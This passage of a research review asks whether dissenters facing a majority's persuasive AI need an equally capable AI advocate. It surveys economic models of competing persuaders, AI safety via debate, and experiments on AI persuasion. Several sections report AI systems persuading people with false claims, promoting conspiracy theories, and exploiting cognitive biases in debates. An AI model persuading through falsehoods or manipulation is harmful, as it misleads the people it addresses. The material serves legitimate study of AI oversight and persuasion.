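The winner of an argument isn't necessarily the better advocate, because the winning side may have had the better case. Having the advocates swap sides separates their skill from the strength of the case. Suppose advocate A argues for a dam and advocate B argues against it, and 80% of the listeners end up in favour. The advocates then swap sides in front of a similar group, and 60% end up in favour. The average, 70%, reflects how strong the case for the dam is with these listeners, and the ten-point difference from that average in each round reflects A's advantage over B. If A and B were equally good, support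 for the dam would be the same both times, though not necessarily 50%.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) applies the same idea to many AI agents at once. In each of its 1,049 games, one agent wants something that another holds, and every agent plays both roles against every other. A statistical model can then separate the effects of the agent that asks, the agent that holds the resource, and the particular pairing. This separation is useful because a role can matter whichever agent fills it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of AI bargaining, found that all 13 of its models had an advantage when selling.

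Swapping can't detect a bias that the advocates share. If A and B are both better at arguing for the dam than against it, the dam will get the same support both times, as it would if the advocates were unbiased and the case for the dam were stronger. This worry is realistic, because Carro and colleagues found that all four of their models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. In the 2026 benchmark, all four models were also better at moving people towards the liberal position than the conservative one (by 26.2 and 11.8 percentage points respectively for Claude). Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the models argued the liberal side better or whether the people on the conservative side were easier to persuade.

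The test also needs many listeners, because each person can hear the arguments for the first time only once. If testers split the 20 dissenters into two groups of ten, even a difference of 40 percentage points between the groups could be due to chance. To get enough listeners, they would have to use strangers, who did not grow up in the valley and may respond differently.

Finally, someone has to decide what moves with the AI when it switches sides. If A keeps the hydrological survey, the test measures the survey as part of A's ability. If the survey stays with the side arguing for the dam, the test compares only the models, and both advocates can pass it while the 20 still have worse information.

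### Giving both sides the same model

It would be simpler to give the dissenters a copy of the majority's AI. Both advocates would then reason equally well and start with the same general knowledge, so nobody would have to test them. The all-Opus markets in Project Deal worked like this.

But the Levers study shows how differently the same model can perform. The 80 could pay for enough computing time for their copy to write 12 drafts of every reply and send the most persuasive, while the dissenters' copy sent its first draft. The 80 could also give their copy better instructions or the results of its earlier conversations.

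An advocate's results also depend on its client. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), AI agents played bargaining games with and without their users' help. On average, the agents earned 13.7% more when the user took part throughout. Consulting the user only at the start raised earnings by 7.0%, and a user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference. If the 80 appoint an experienced campaigner to direct their copy, and the woman with the water bill types one question into hers, she will have a weaker advocate even though the software is the same.

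Identical copies also have identical leanings. If the model is biased towards building things, one copy argues in line with that bias and the other argues against it. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that the second copy would be less persuasive. However, their AI judge chose the same side in about 85% of its decisions on a given question, whichever models were debating, which leaves limited room for the debaters' leanings to change the outcome. Shared ignorance may be a bigger problem. If the model has a wrong figure for the risk of flooding downstream, neither copy is likely to correct the other. Two different models of similar ability might be less equal but still give the man from the valley a better chance of hearing about the mistake.

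All of this assumes that the supplier will let the dissenters use the model in the first place.

### Letting the dissenters choose

When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. Similarly, the 80 in the majority could build two advocates, let the 20 dissenters choose one, and have to use the other themselves. If the 80 built one advocate with a strength of 10 and another with a strength of 6, the 20 would take the stronger one and leave the 80 with the weaker. The safest choice for the 80 is therefore to make the two equal, and no outsider has to measure them.

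The rule works for cake because children can see which piece is bigger, but dissenters may not be able to tell which advocate is stronger. Chen and colleagues' study of costs cites research showing that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how much it persuades. Carro and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked a model to compare individual arguments. It rated arguments that went against the debater's own leanings as clearer and more relevant, although debaters won less often when arguing against their leanings. The 80 could exploit this by making the weaker advocate sound more impressive. The 20 could protect themselves by trying both advocates on many strangers before choosing, but that would require most of what a swapping test needs.

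Letting the 20 choose their advocate also doesn't help if both advocates are better at arguing for the majority. Suppose each has a strength of 10 when it argues for the dam and 4 when it argues against it. The advocates are equal, but whichever one the 20 choose, they argue with a strength of 4 against the majority's 10. The 80 could cause this unintentionally by training both advocates on their own engineers' documents. Letting the 20 build the pair and the 80 choose would only reverse the problem, since the 20 could build two advocates much better at opposing the dam.

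Loyalty is even harder to secure this way. Once the man from the valley is relying on an advocate, it could argue less forcefully against the majority's AI or pass on what he told it about his childhood home, even if it argued superbly against the dam in every trial. If the 80 built both advocates and he chose one, he has no particular reason to trust either more than the other.

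## Does a contest between equal advocates favour the truth?

Even if the 20 obtain an advocate that is loyal to them and as capable as the majority's AI, they could still end up believing something false. Since the 1980s, economists have built models in which rival parties each choose what to tell a listener who has to make up her mind. Competition brings out the truth in some of these models, but in others it has no effect or helps to hide the truth. The results depend mostly on what the parties can prove, what they want, and how much the listener already knows.

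### Opposed parties and checkable facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study parties who provide verifiable information, which means that they can hide a fact but cannot invent one. They found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can protect even a listener who knows little about the subject and doesn't think about anyone's motives. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

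1. Suppose the woman with the water bill is about to reach a conclusion that the full facts don't support.
2. The two sides want opposite things, so one of them would gain if she changed her mind.
3. That side knows the missing facts and can prove them to her.
4. So it will, and she won't be left with the mistaken conclusion.

The argument requires that whichever side would benefit from a fact knows it and can get the dissenter to consider it, but the two sides don't have to be equally eloquent.

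Suppose the majority claims that the dam will cut water bills by a tenth, and ten checkable facts bear on the claim, six favouring the majority and four favouring the dissenters. Each fact doubles the odds for its side. The woman initially puts the odds that the claim is true at 1 to 8. She believes what she hears and doesn't consider what either side has left out. If she hears m facts from the majority's AI and d facts from her own advocate, her final odds are 1/8 × 2^(m − d).

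| Who argues with her | Facts for and against | Final odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's AI alone | 6 and 0 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Two equal advocates | 6 and 4 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The majority's AI and an advocate that finds only half its facts | 6 and 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

With an equal advocate, she still doubts the claim, though less than before. She comes to believe it if her advocate misses two facts or if she has no advocate. The first two facts lower her probability by 22 points and the last two lower it by another 33, so getting halfway to parity gives her less than half the benefit.

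Equal advocates bring her to the conclusion she would have reached by reading all ten facts herself. That conclusion could still be wrong, because the dam might cut bills even though the available evidence is too weak to overcome her doubts. It also depends on her starting odds. A neighbour who started at 1 to 2 would hear the same ten facts and end at 2 to 1 in favour, so a fair contest can leave two reasonable people on opposite sides.

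Both sides may nevertheless look forward to the contest. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other closer to her own view, on average. Suppose a supporter of the dam is at 8 to 1 and the woman is at 1 to 8, and both will learn one fact that is twice as likely to favour the true side as the false one. The supporter expects the woman's probability to rise from 11% to about 15%. The woman expects the supporter's to fall by the same amount. If the 80 are confident in their case, this gives them a reason to accept equal advocates in advance, though the result may disappoint them.

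A dissenter might also manage without an advocate. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows the relevant questions and what the parties want. If the woman knows that there are ten facts and that the majority's AI has all of them, she can infer from hearing only six that the other four go against it. She then ends at 1 to 2 without an advocate. This is a problem for the claim that parity is required, since teaching people to ask what is missing might achieve the same result.

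However, people who face a much more capable AI usually won't know how many facts there are, and many don't think about what it leaves unsaid. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model buyers who similarly fail to draw conclusions from what a seller doesn't disclose. They found that neither competition between sellers nor the presence of more sophisticated buyers necessarily protects these buyers, and that campaigns to educate consumers can encourage exploitation. Unlike the two sides in the reservoir dispute, rival sellers don't always gain from exposing what another seller hides.

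### Finding the facts

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already know the facts. If somebody has to look for the facts, one could hire a neutral investigator instead of two advocates. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to prefer the advocates. They assume that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so her pay can depend only on the decision that follows.

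Suppose an investigator can look for evidence for the dam and for evidence against it. Each search costs her £100 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If she finds evidence on only one side, the town acts on it. If she finds both or neither, nothing changes. She is paid only if something changes, since otherwise she could collect her fee without searching. One search gives her a 40% chance of being paid, and doing both raises it only to 48%, because the second search may cancel out the first. The second search is worthwhile only if her fee is at least £1,250. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no fee would be enough.

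Now suppose two advocates search for evidence on opposite sides, and each gets paid if her side wins. Each has a 24% chance of winning, so a fee of about £417 covers the cost of searching. The town gets the same evidence for an expected £200 instead of £600. The advocates are cheaper because neither has to look for evidence that would undo her own work.

This argument only partly applies to AI. An AI model doesn't collect a fee, although a developer could create a similar problem by rewarding it in training whenever people acted on its advice. And if searching takes almost no effort, there is less need for an incentive to do it.

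Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Shin finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn something even when neither party proves its case.

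For example, suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that the rock under the dam is sound or unsound. If it is sound, the majority's AI has a 90% chance of finding proof. If it is unsound, her weaker advocate has a 50% chance of proving that. Neither finds proof. The chance of this was 10% if the rock is sound and 50% if it isn't, so the odds are now 5 to 1 that it is unsound. She should therefore put the burden of proof on the side that was better able to meet it. If she reasons this way, the majority's advantage partly counts against it, because a stronger AI's failure to find proof is stronger evidence that the rock is unsound, and she has less need of an equal advocate.

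But if both advocates had a 90% chance of finding proof, she would learn nothing from their silence. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, argue that this can weaken the incentive to search. When only one interest group investigates a question and reports nothing, the decision-maker suspects it of hiding bad news, so the group works hard to have something to report. When two opposed groups investigate the same question, the decision-maker can't tell which of them is hiding something, so silence hurts each of them less. The effect depends on a listener who draws conclusions from silence, because one who takes everything at face value wouldn't put that pressure on the majority's AI even if it were the only advocate.

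Other models are less favourable to advocates than Shin's. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) compares a court that considers only the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence, and finds that neither method is better in general. Suppose nine engineers estimate that the dam will save households between £10 and £30 a year, averaging £20, and a tenth says £200. The average of all ten is £38. If each advocate presents the estimate that most favours its side and the woman splits the difference between £10 and £200, she gets £105. Kim's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (2014) likewise finds that when someone has to acquire the information, which system is more accurate depends on the circumstances.

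### When competitors keep quiet

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked when competition adds information whatever the competitors happen to want. In the working-paper version of the article, they begin with a case in which it removes information. Two companies each sell a drug that works for one patient in five. Half the patients always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work for them. The other half buy only if a drug has a better than even chance of working. Each company can publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work. The companies' shares of all patients are:

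| | B hides its test | B publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| **A hides its test** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **A publishes its test** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Company A sells more by hiding its drug's test results, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. So both hide their results, although both would sell more if both published. A single company that owned both drugs would publish both sets of results. But if each company could also test its rival's drug, each would want to publish the rival's results, and patients could learn all the results.

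The same could happen in the valley. Suppose the dissenters propose mending the town's leaking pipes instead of building a dam. If only the majority's AI can work out what the dam would cost, and only the dissenters' advocate can work out the cost of the pipes, each side may withhold its estimate. Neither cost would then come out, even though the advocates are equally capable. They need access to each other's plans as well as equal skill.

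Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition, Blackwell-connectedness, holds if each persuader, whatever the others have revealed, can alone provide any further information that all of them could provide together. When it holds, persuaders cannot reveal more by colluding than by competing. If collusion did reveal more, at least one persuader would have to prefer that outcome and could bring it about alone, so the competitive outcome would not have been stable. If the condition fails, there are always some persuader preferences for which collusion would reveal more.

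An advocate that can find only two of its four facts doesn't meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that collusion would not have been more informative, which is a low standard if both sides want to hide the same thing. The guarantee also assumes that the persuaders choose what to reveal at the same time. In a conversation, the majority's AI might avoid mentioning floods because the dissenters' advocate would reply by mentioning a dam that burst, and the advocate might avoid the subject for a similar reason.

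### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of having AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, as a way to train them on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The human decides which agent provided the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

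They illustrate the method with a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a certain range, but it also works for water bills. Suppose the majority's AI claims that the dam will save 1,024 households £50,000 in total. The woman cannot check 1,024 bills. Her advocate says the total is false, so the majority's AI must give a separate total for each half of the households. If the whole is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and her advocate points to it. After ten such steps a single bill remains, which the woman can check herself, having seen only a small part of the full calculation. If the original total was right, the majority's AI can give correct figures at every step and will win.

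Irving and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a computer program that can run only a short check. If a single AI offers it a proof, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If two AIs debate perfectly over many rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to achieve it.

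Developers would train each debater against a copy of itself, so the method matches the debaters evenly. But the debaters can also choose their answers, and may even give the same one. The majority's AI and the dissenters' advocate, however, already have their sides, so on a factual question with two possible answers, one of them will have to defend a false answer.

A capable liar might also do so much computing that an honest opponent couldn't keep up. In the original scheme, the honest debater sometimes needed an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one can take exponentially many. So with the right rules, an honest advocate might be able to compete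 with an opponent that has far more computing power. That weakens the case for strict equality, at least for questions that people can break down into small steps and check.

### Advocates that want more than to win

Competing AIs need not be perfectly opposed. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems, none of which is fully aligned with her interests. For example, a doctor asks AIs made by different drug companies for advice. Each AI's goals are to help the patient recover and to sell its own company's drug. The sales goals cancel out across the companies, so the average of the AIs' goals matches the doctor's.

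Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user if the facts are y, and let U₁(a, y) and U₂(a, y) be how good it is for two AIs. The condition is that there are non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c for which

w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + c

is within a small error ε of u(a, y), for every action and every state of the facts. Suppose also that a perfectly loyal AI could teach the user her best action. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no AI could gain by changing only its own behaviour, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that loyal AI. If either AI switched to helping her fully, she would do as well as she could with a loyal one. In equilibrium neither AI gains from such a switch. Since their combined interests nearly match hers, she can't have much to gain from it either.

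Two advocates that aim only to win do not satisfy this condition in any useful way. The majority's AI tries to get the woman to support the dam and her advocate tries to get her to oppose it, whether or not the dam is a good idea. Any weighted combination of these aims depends only on what she decides, not on the facts. If a right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, the smallest possible ε is one half, which guarantees only that she will do at most 1 worse, and that is true whatever she decides. If both AIs also gave some weight, in theory even a little, to what is good for her, their opposing aims could cancel out and leave her interests. This is a reason to consider the advocates' aims as well as their capabilities.

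The result also requires a lot of the user, who must know how each AI will behave before she talks to it and respond in the best possible way. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a less strategic user, and for one who tries every AI and then relies only on the one that serves her best. But this last user must be able to tell which AI that is, which the participants in Project Deal apparently found hard.

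They also used answers to opinion polls to test whether the condition is realistic. On a wide range of questions, a weighted mix of several language models' opinions matched a person's opinions better than any single model's did. This shows that such a mix can exist, but not whether those models would be honest if they were competing to influence that person.

### When she cannot check or follow the argument

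The ten-fact example assumed that nobody could lie. If the majority's AI invents four extra facts that the woman cannot check, she hears ten facts on its side and four on the other. Even with an honest advocate that found everything, she would end at 8 to 1, the same odds that the majority's AI reached with its six true facts when she had no advocate. In the simplest case of this problem, given by Irving and colleagues, two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

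A claim without proof is informative only if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a single biased expert withholds substantial information. Two experts can sometimes reveal much more. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by the economist Marco Battaglini that full disclosure is generally possible with two experts when the uncertainty has several dimensions. The listener can rely on each expert on matters where that expert has no reason to mislead her. For instance, if the 80 live directly below the dam, their AI has little reason to lie about whether the dam will burst, though it may well lie about the bills.

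Penalties for lying can help too. Kartik and colleagues found that when concealing or falsifying information carries a penalty, each persuader's honesty encourages the others to be honest, under some conditions. When disclosing information is burdensome instead, each persuader discloses less if the others disclose more, and adding a persuader can leave the listener worse off. Adding an advocate for the 20 might therefore help less than penalising false claims and making proof easier to provide.

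Some arguments consist entirely of checkable steps but are too long for anyone to check. In the debate about 1,024 bills, the woman's advocate could always tell which half was wrong. But if the majority's AI presents a flood model with a million interacting steps, her advocate may be confident that the result is wrong without being able to find the error. Two equally capable AIs can both be unable to find it, which leaves the judge with no single step to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a December 2020 forum post about it.

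Even short and honest arguments use up attention. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages, but an AI that never gets tired could easily do so. Equal time would prevent that, but it can also hide the fact that the majority has more evidence. If the woman can absorb only six of the ten facts and hears three from each side, her odds stay at 1 to 8, although all ten would have moved them to 1 to 2.

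An advocate that knows its listener can choose which facts take up her limited attention. *Hypertargeting, Limited Attention, and Privacy* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2013) models companies and campaigns that use personal data to do this. In the model, a ban on collecting the data can help people who are naive about the practice and hear from few competitors. A 2019 version shows that selective disclosure can benefit both the persuader and the listener. The woman with the water bill may be glad that an AI skips the hydrology and tells her about bills, as long as someone who wants her to hear about the farms can choose a few facts for her too.

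### Disputes about values

The claim that the dam will cut bills by a tenth is either true or false. Whether cheaper water is worth the loss of the valley is a value judgement, and the models are of little help with it.

Suppose the dam would save the woman £100 a year, and keeping the valley is worth £150 a year to her, so she opposes the dam. The majority's AI could change her mind by convincing her that she would save £200. Her advocate can prove that this is false. But the AI could also persuade her to care less about the valley, until keeping it was worth only £50 to her. No survey can show that either £150 or £50 is the wrong figure.

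Collina and colleagues keep the user's interests fixed and ask how well the conversation serves them. If the conversation changes those interests, it can be judged by either the old ones or the new ones. The dam is a mistake by the values the woman had before and a good decision by the ones she has now, and their theorem does not determine which values to use. Milgrom and Roberts's argument has the same limit, because it relies on one side being able to prove that she has made a mistake.

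Good arguments sometimes win moral disputes, and someone who thinks that moral claims can be true or false might reply that they tend to. If the woman objected when another town flooded its valley for £300 a year, an AI can ask her why she would accept £100 for this one, and she may realise that she has been inconsistent. But the man who grew up in the valley might refuse any amount of money for it without contradicting himself, so consistency doesn't settle the matter. Mill thought it most important to hear both sides on moral and political questions, but these models support his view least on those questions.

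If the two advocates are equally good at changing what she cares about, their efforts may roughly cancel out and leave her values unchanged. A defender of parity could welcome that, since the decision then reflects her values and not those of whoever has the better AI. This is a reasonable argument about her independence, but it gives no reason to think her original values were correct.

Most real disputes are about both facts and values. If 15 of the 20 oppose the reservoir because they doubt the savings and five because they love the valley, equal advocates could help the 15 find out whether they are right. For the other five, equal advocates have to be justified by something other than truth.

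## What happens when people hear two AI advocates instead of one?

The formal models assume a lot about how people listen, but a few experiments have let people hear two AIs argue. Most research on AI persuasion has used only one AI, so it provides a baseline for what might happen to the 20 if nobody answered the majority's AI.

### One AI and no reply

Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert human persuaders, published four experiments in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

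The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The competitive debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
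| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. These figures probably overstate how many people would switch in the valley, because they include people who would have changed their answer anyway and because the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue well. Chen and colleagues, who subtracted the change in a control group, reported much lower figures. Still, a dissenter whose best friend was a champion debater would have a weaker advocate than the majority's AI.

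The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote and how fast. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims for only 75%, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too. Participants rarely noticed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

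This suggests a less demanding remedy than parity. If a rule limited the majority's AI to human speed and length, the 20 might not need an AI of their own, because a human advocate as good as a coached champion could match it. An ordinary person would not be enough, since the AI was still about twice as persuasive as one under those limits.

It also suggests a problem with parity. Two unrestricted AIs could give the woman with the water bill more than 70 claims in half an hour, some of them false. Her advocate would need to be good at finding the other AI's mistakes as well as making its own claims.

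Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They had not planned this follow-up in advance, but its results fit earlier evidence from the Levers study, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of an AI's effect remained after a month. So if the majority's AI talked to each dissenter once, most of those it persuaded might return to their original view within a year. By then, though, the 80 could already have started building the dam. The AI could also talk to the dissenters every evening, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

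### Rival messages before AI

Political scientists studied competing messages long before AI could write them. Much of this work is about framing, which means emphasizing one consideration in a dispute over another.

Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would allow an extremist group to hold a rally. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. Other participants heard both considerations. This did more than cancel the effect of each message, because it also helped people give answers that matched their own values more closely.

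Chong and Druckman (2007) found that the effect of hearing competing arguments depends on how strong each one is. They had one group of people rate arguments, including some about a plan to limit urban growth, and showed other people different combinations. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to pull people towards the middle. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, and strength mattered more than repetition. Weak arguments sometimes backfired when people saw them next to a strong opposing one. A dissenter's cause might therefore fare better with no advocate than with one much worse than the majority's. But "strong" here means that people found an argument convincing, and a misleading appeal to fear might convince them too.

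In a later study (2010), Chong and Druckman spread the messages over time, and most people gave more weight to the one they had heard most recently. A dissenter who hears her own advocate in March and the majority's AI the night before an April vote may get little benefit from having heard both.

These experiments used short, fixed messages. Their results may not apply to AI advocates, which can answer questions and respond to what the other side has just said.

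### Two AIs and one right answer

Researchers who study AI debate often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the human judge can question it. The comparison shows what changes when a person hears a second AI.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the other format, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

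Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate (two AI advocates) and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy (one). Among people with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, who improved with both, it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Sceptics are the closest group to dissenters in this experiment, so the evidence for a second AI is weakest for the people equal access is supposed to protect.

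Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures for people with mainstream beliefs show what difference the second AI made. The first column below covers only conversations in which a single AI argued against the person's initial answer, as the majority's AI would.

| | One AI, arguing against the person's answer | Two AIs, on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| People who started right and ended wrong | 61% | 13% |
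| People who started wrong and ended right | 78% | 43% |

The second AI stopped most people from giving up a right answer and many from giving up a wrong one. An advocate helps the woman with the water bill a great deal if she is right that the savings are exaggerated, but it may keep her from changing her mind if she is wrong.

Whether dissenters end up better informed then depends on how often the majority is right. On these figures, a lone AI would leave people with more accurate beliefs than a debate would if it was right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with them. This estimate is rough, because the figures for a lone AI come from only 116 conversations, and a majority's AI might argue less honestly if no other AI could reply. Still, a second AI need not improve accuracy when the first is usually right. Anyone who defends equal access as a way to reach the truth has to think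 that majorities are often wrong, or that nobody can tell in advance when they are wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

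The gain from debate looks more impressive than it is because the two groups started at different levels. Each question had two possible answers, so judges who abandoned their first impression and guessed would score about 50%. That alone could explain more than half of the debate group's improvement. The group also had only about 90 people, too few for its final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The result is in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues' but adds less support than the headline figures suggest.

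Combining the judges' answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read a debate and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question after reading a debate, but the discussion added no benefit beyond that of the debate itself. If the 20 had to decide together whether the savings were real, they might do best to hear both advocates, form their own opinions, and then vote.

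Carro and colleagues also had several copies of the same AI model judge a debate and then discuss it. In panels of three, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. When the panels consisted of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. These results are not evidence about how human dissenters respond to a majority, but they would matter if the 20 let AIs judge the arguments for them.

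A second advocate may not protect people from manipulative rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about a fictional detective case and picked the culprit. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit common biases. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side on average, whether it was right or wrong. People who identified the side using this style were less likely to choose it (48%, against 63% of the others), but only 30% identified it.

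However, Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches the same in the manipulative and ordinary versions of each debate, so no debater responded to the manipulation. An advocate who could reply could point out to the woman what the majority's AI was doing. This might help a good deal, since people who noticed the manipulation were less inclined to follow it. The study also included only manipulative debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary attempts at manipulation may have less effect.

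People in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the difference may reflect either an advantage for the first speaker or two cases that were easier than the others. Earlier experiments with an AI judge found an advantage for the second speaker.

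### One AI after another

A dissenter may not hear the two advocates together. The majority's AI might persuade her on Monday, and she might not ask her own advocate about it until Tuesday.

In the closest experiment to this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue either for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Nearly all of the theories were false, yet the arguments against them were not clearly more persuasive than the arguments for them. About 23% of the AI's checkable claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one, but participants rated the arguments promoting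 theories as better.

The people whom the AI had persuaded to believe a theory then talked to another copy of the model, which corrected the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. This is encouraging evidence that one AI can undo what an equally capable AI has just done. But the second AI had the advantage of having the facts on its side, and the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them. A dissenter's advocate would have to convince her that the majority's AI was wrong without a neutral party announcing it, and the majority's AI could then argue with her again.

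In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments on both sides. When it argued for a belief, it raised that belief by only 4.6 points, but when it argued against one, it still lowered it by 11.0. Requiring accuracy from both sides favoured the truth, which giving both sides the same model had not done.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes one at a time to find out why talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. The participants already believed a theory, and an ordinary conversation in the first experiment lowered their belief by 10.9 points. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. Knowing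 that the majority's AI is trying to persuade them may therefore not be enough to protect dissenters.

Making the AI's replies half as long made no detectable difference either. This may not conflict with the finding that AI persuades through the quantity of information it gives, because the shorter conversations still contained about two-thirds as many claims, whereas holding the AI to human speed had cut the number to a third. The experiment could also have missed any difference smaller than about 6 points.

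In their second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. If the same is true of political questions, one good reply from an answering advocate could have most of the effect of a full conversation, and a dissenter would not have to spend as much more time talking to an AI.

A second advocate may not be the only way to protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings before people talked to a persuasive AI, in one study adding information about the AI's motives, and found that they gave some protection. Warnings are very easy to provide, so if they worked well, they would weaken the claim that parity is required. But an advocate might tell the woman which of the majority's figures is wrong, which a warning cannot do.

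### Disputes about political values

The experiments on AI debate measured whether people reached a correct answer, so they are little help with the man who objects to losing the valley he grew up in.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) assigned Americans to argue for or against their own view on issues such as postal voting and trade unions, while a single AI argued against whichever side they were assigned. People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. They also moved further than people who defended their view in an essay without an AI, although few participants wrote essays. Arguing for herself may therefore not protect a dissenter as an advocate could, because she still hears the AI's best arguments for the other side.

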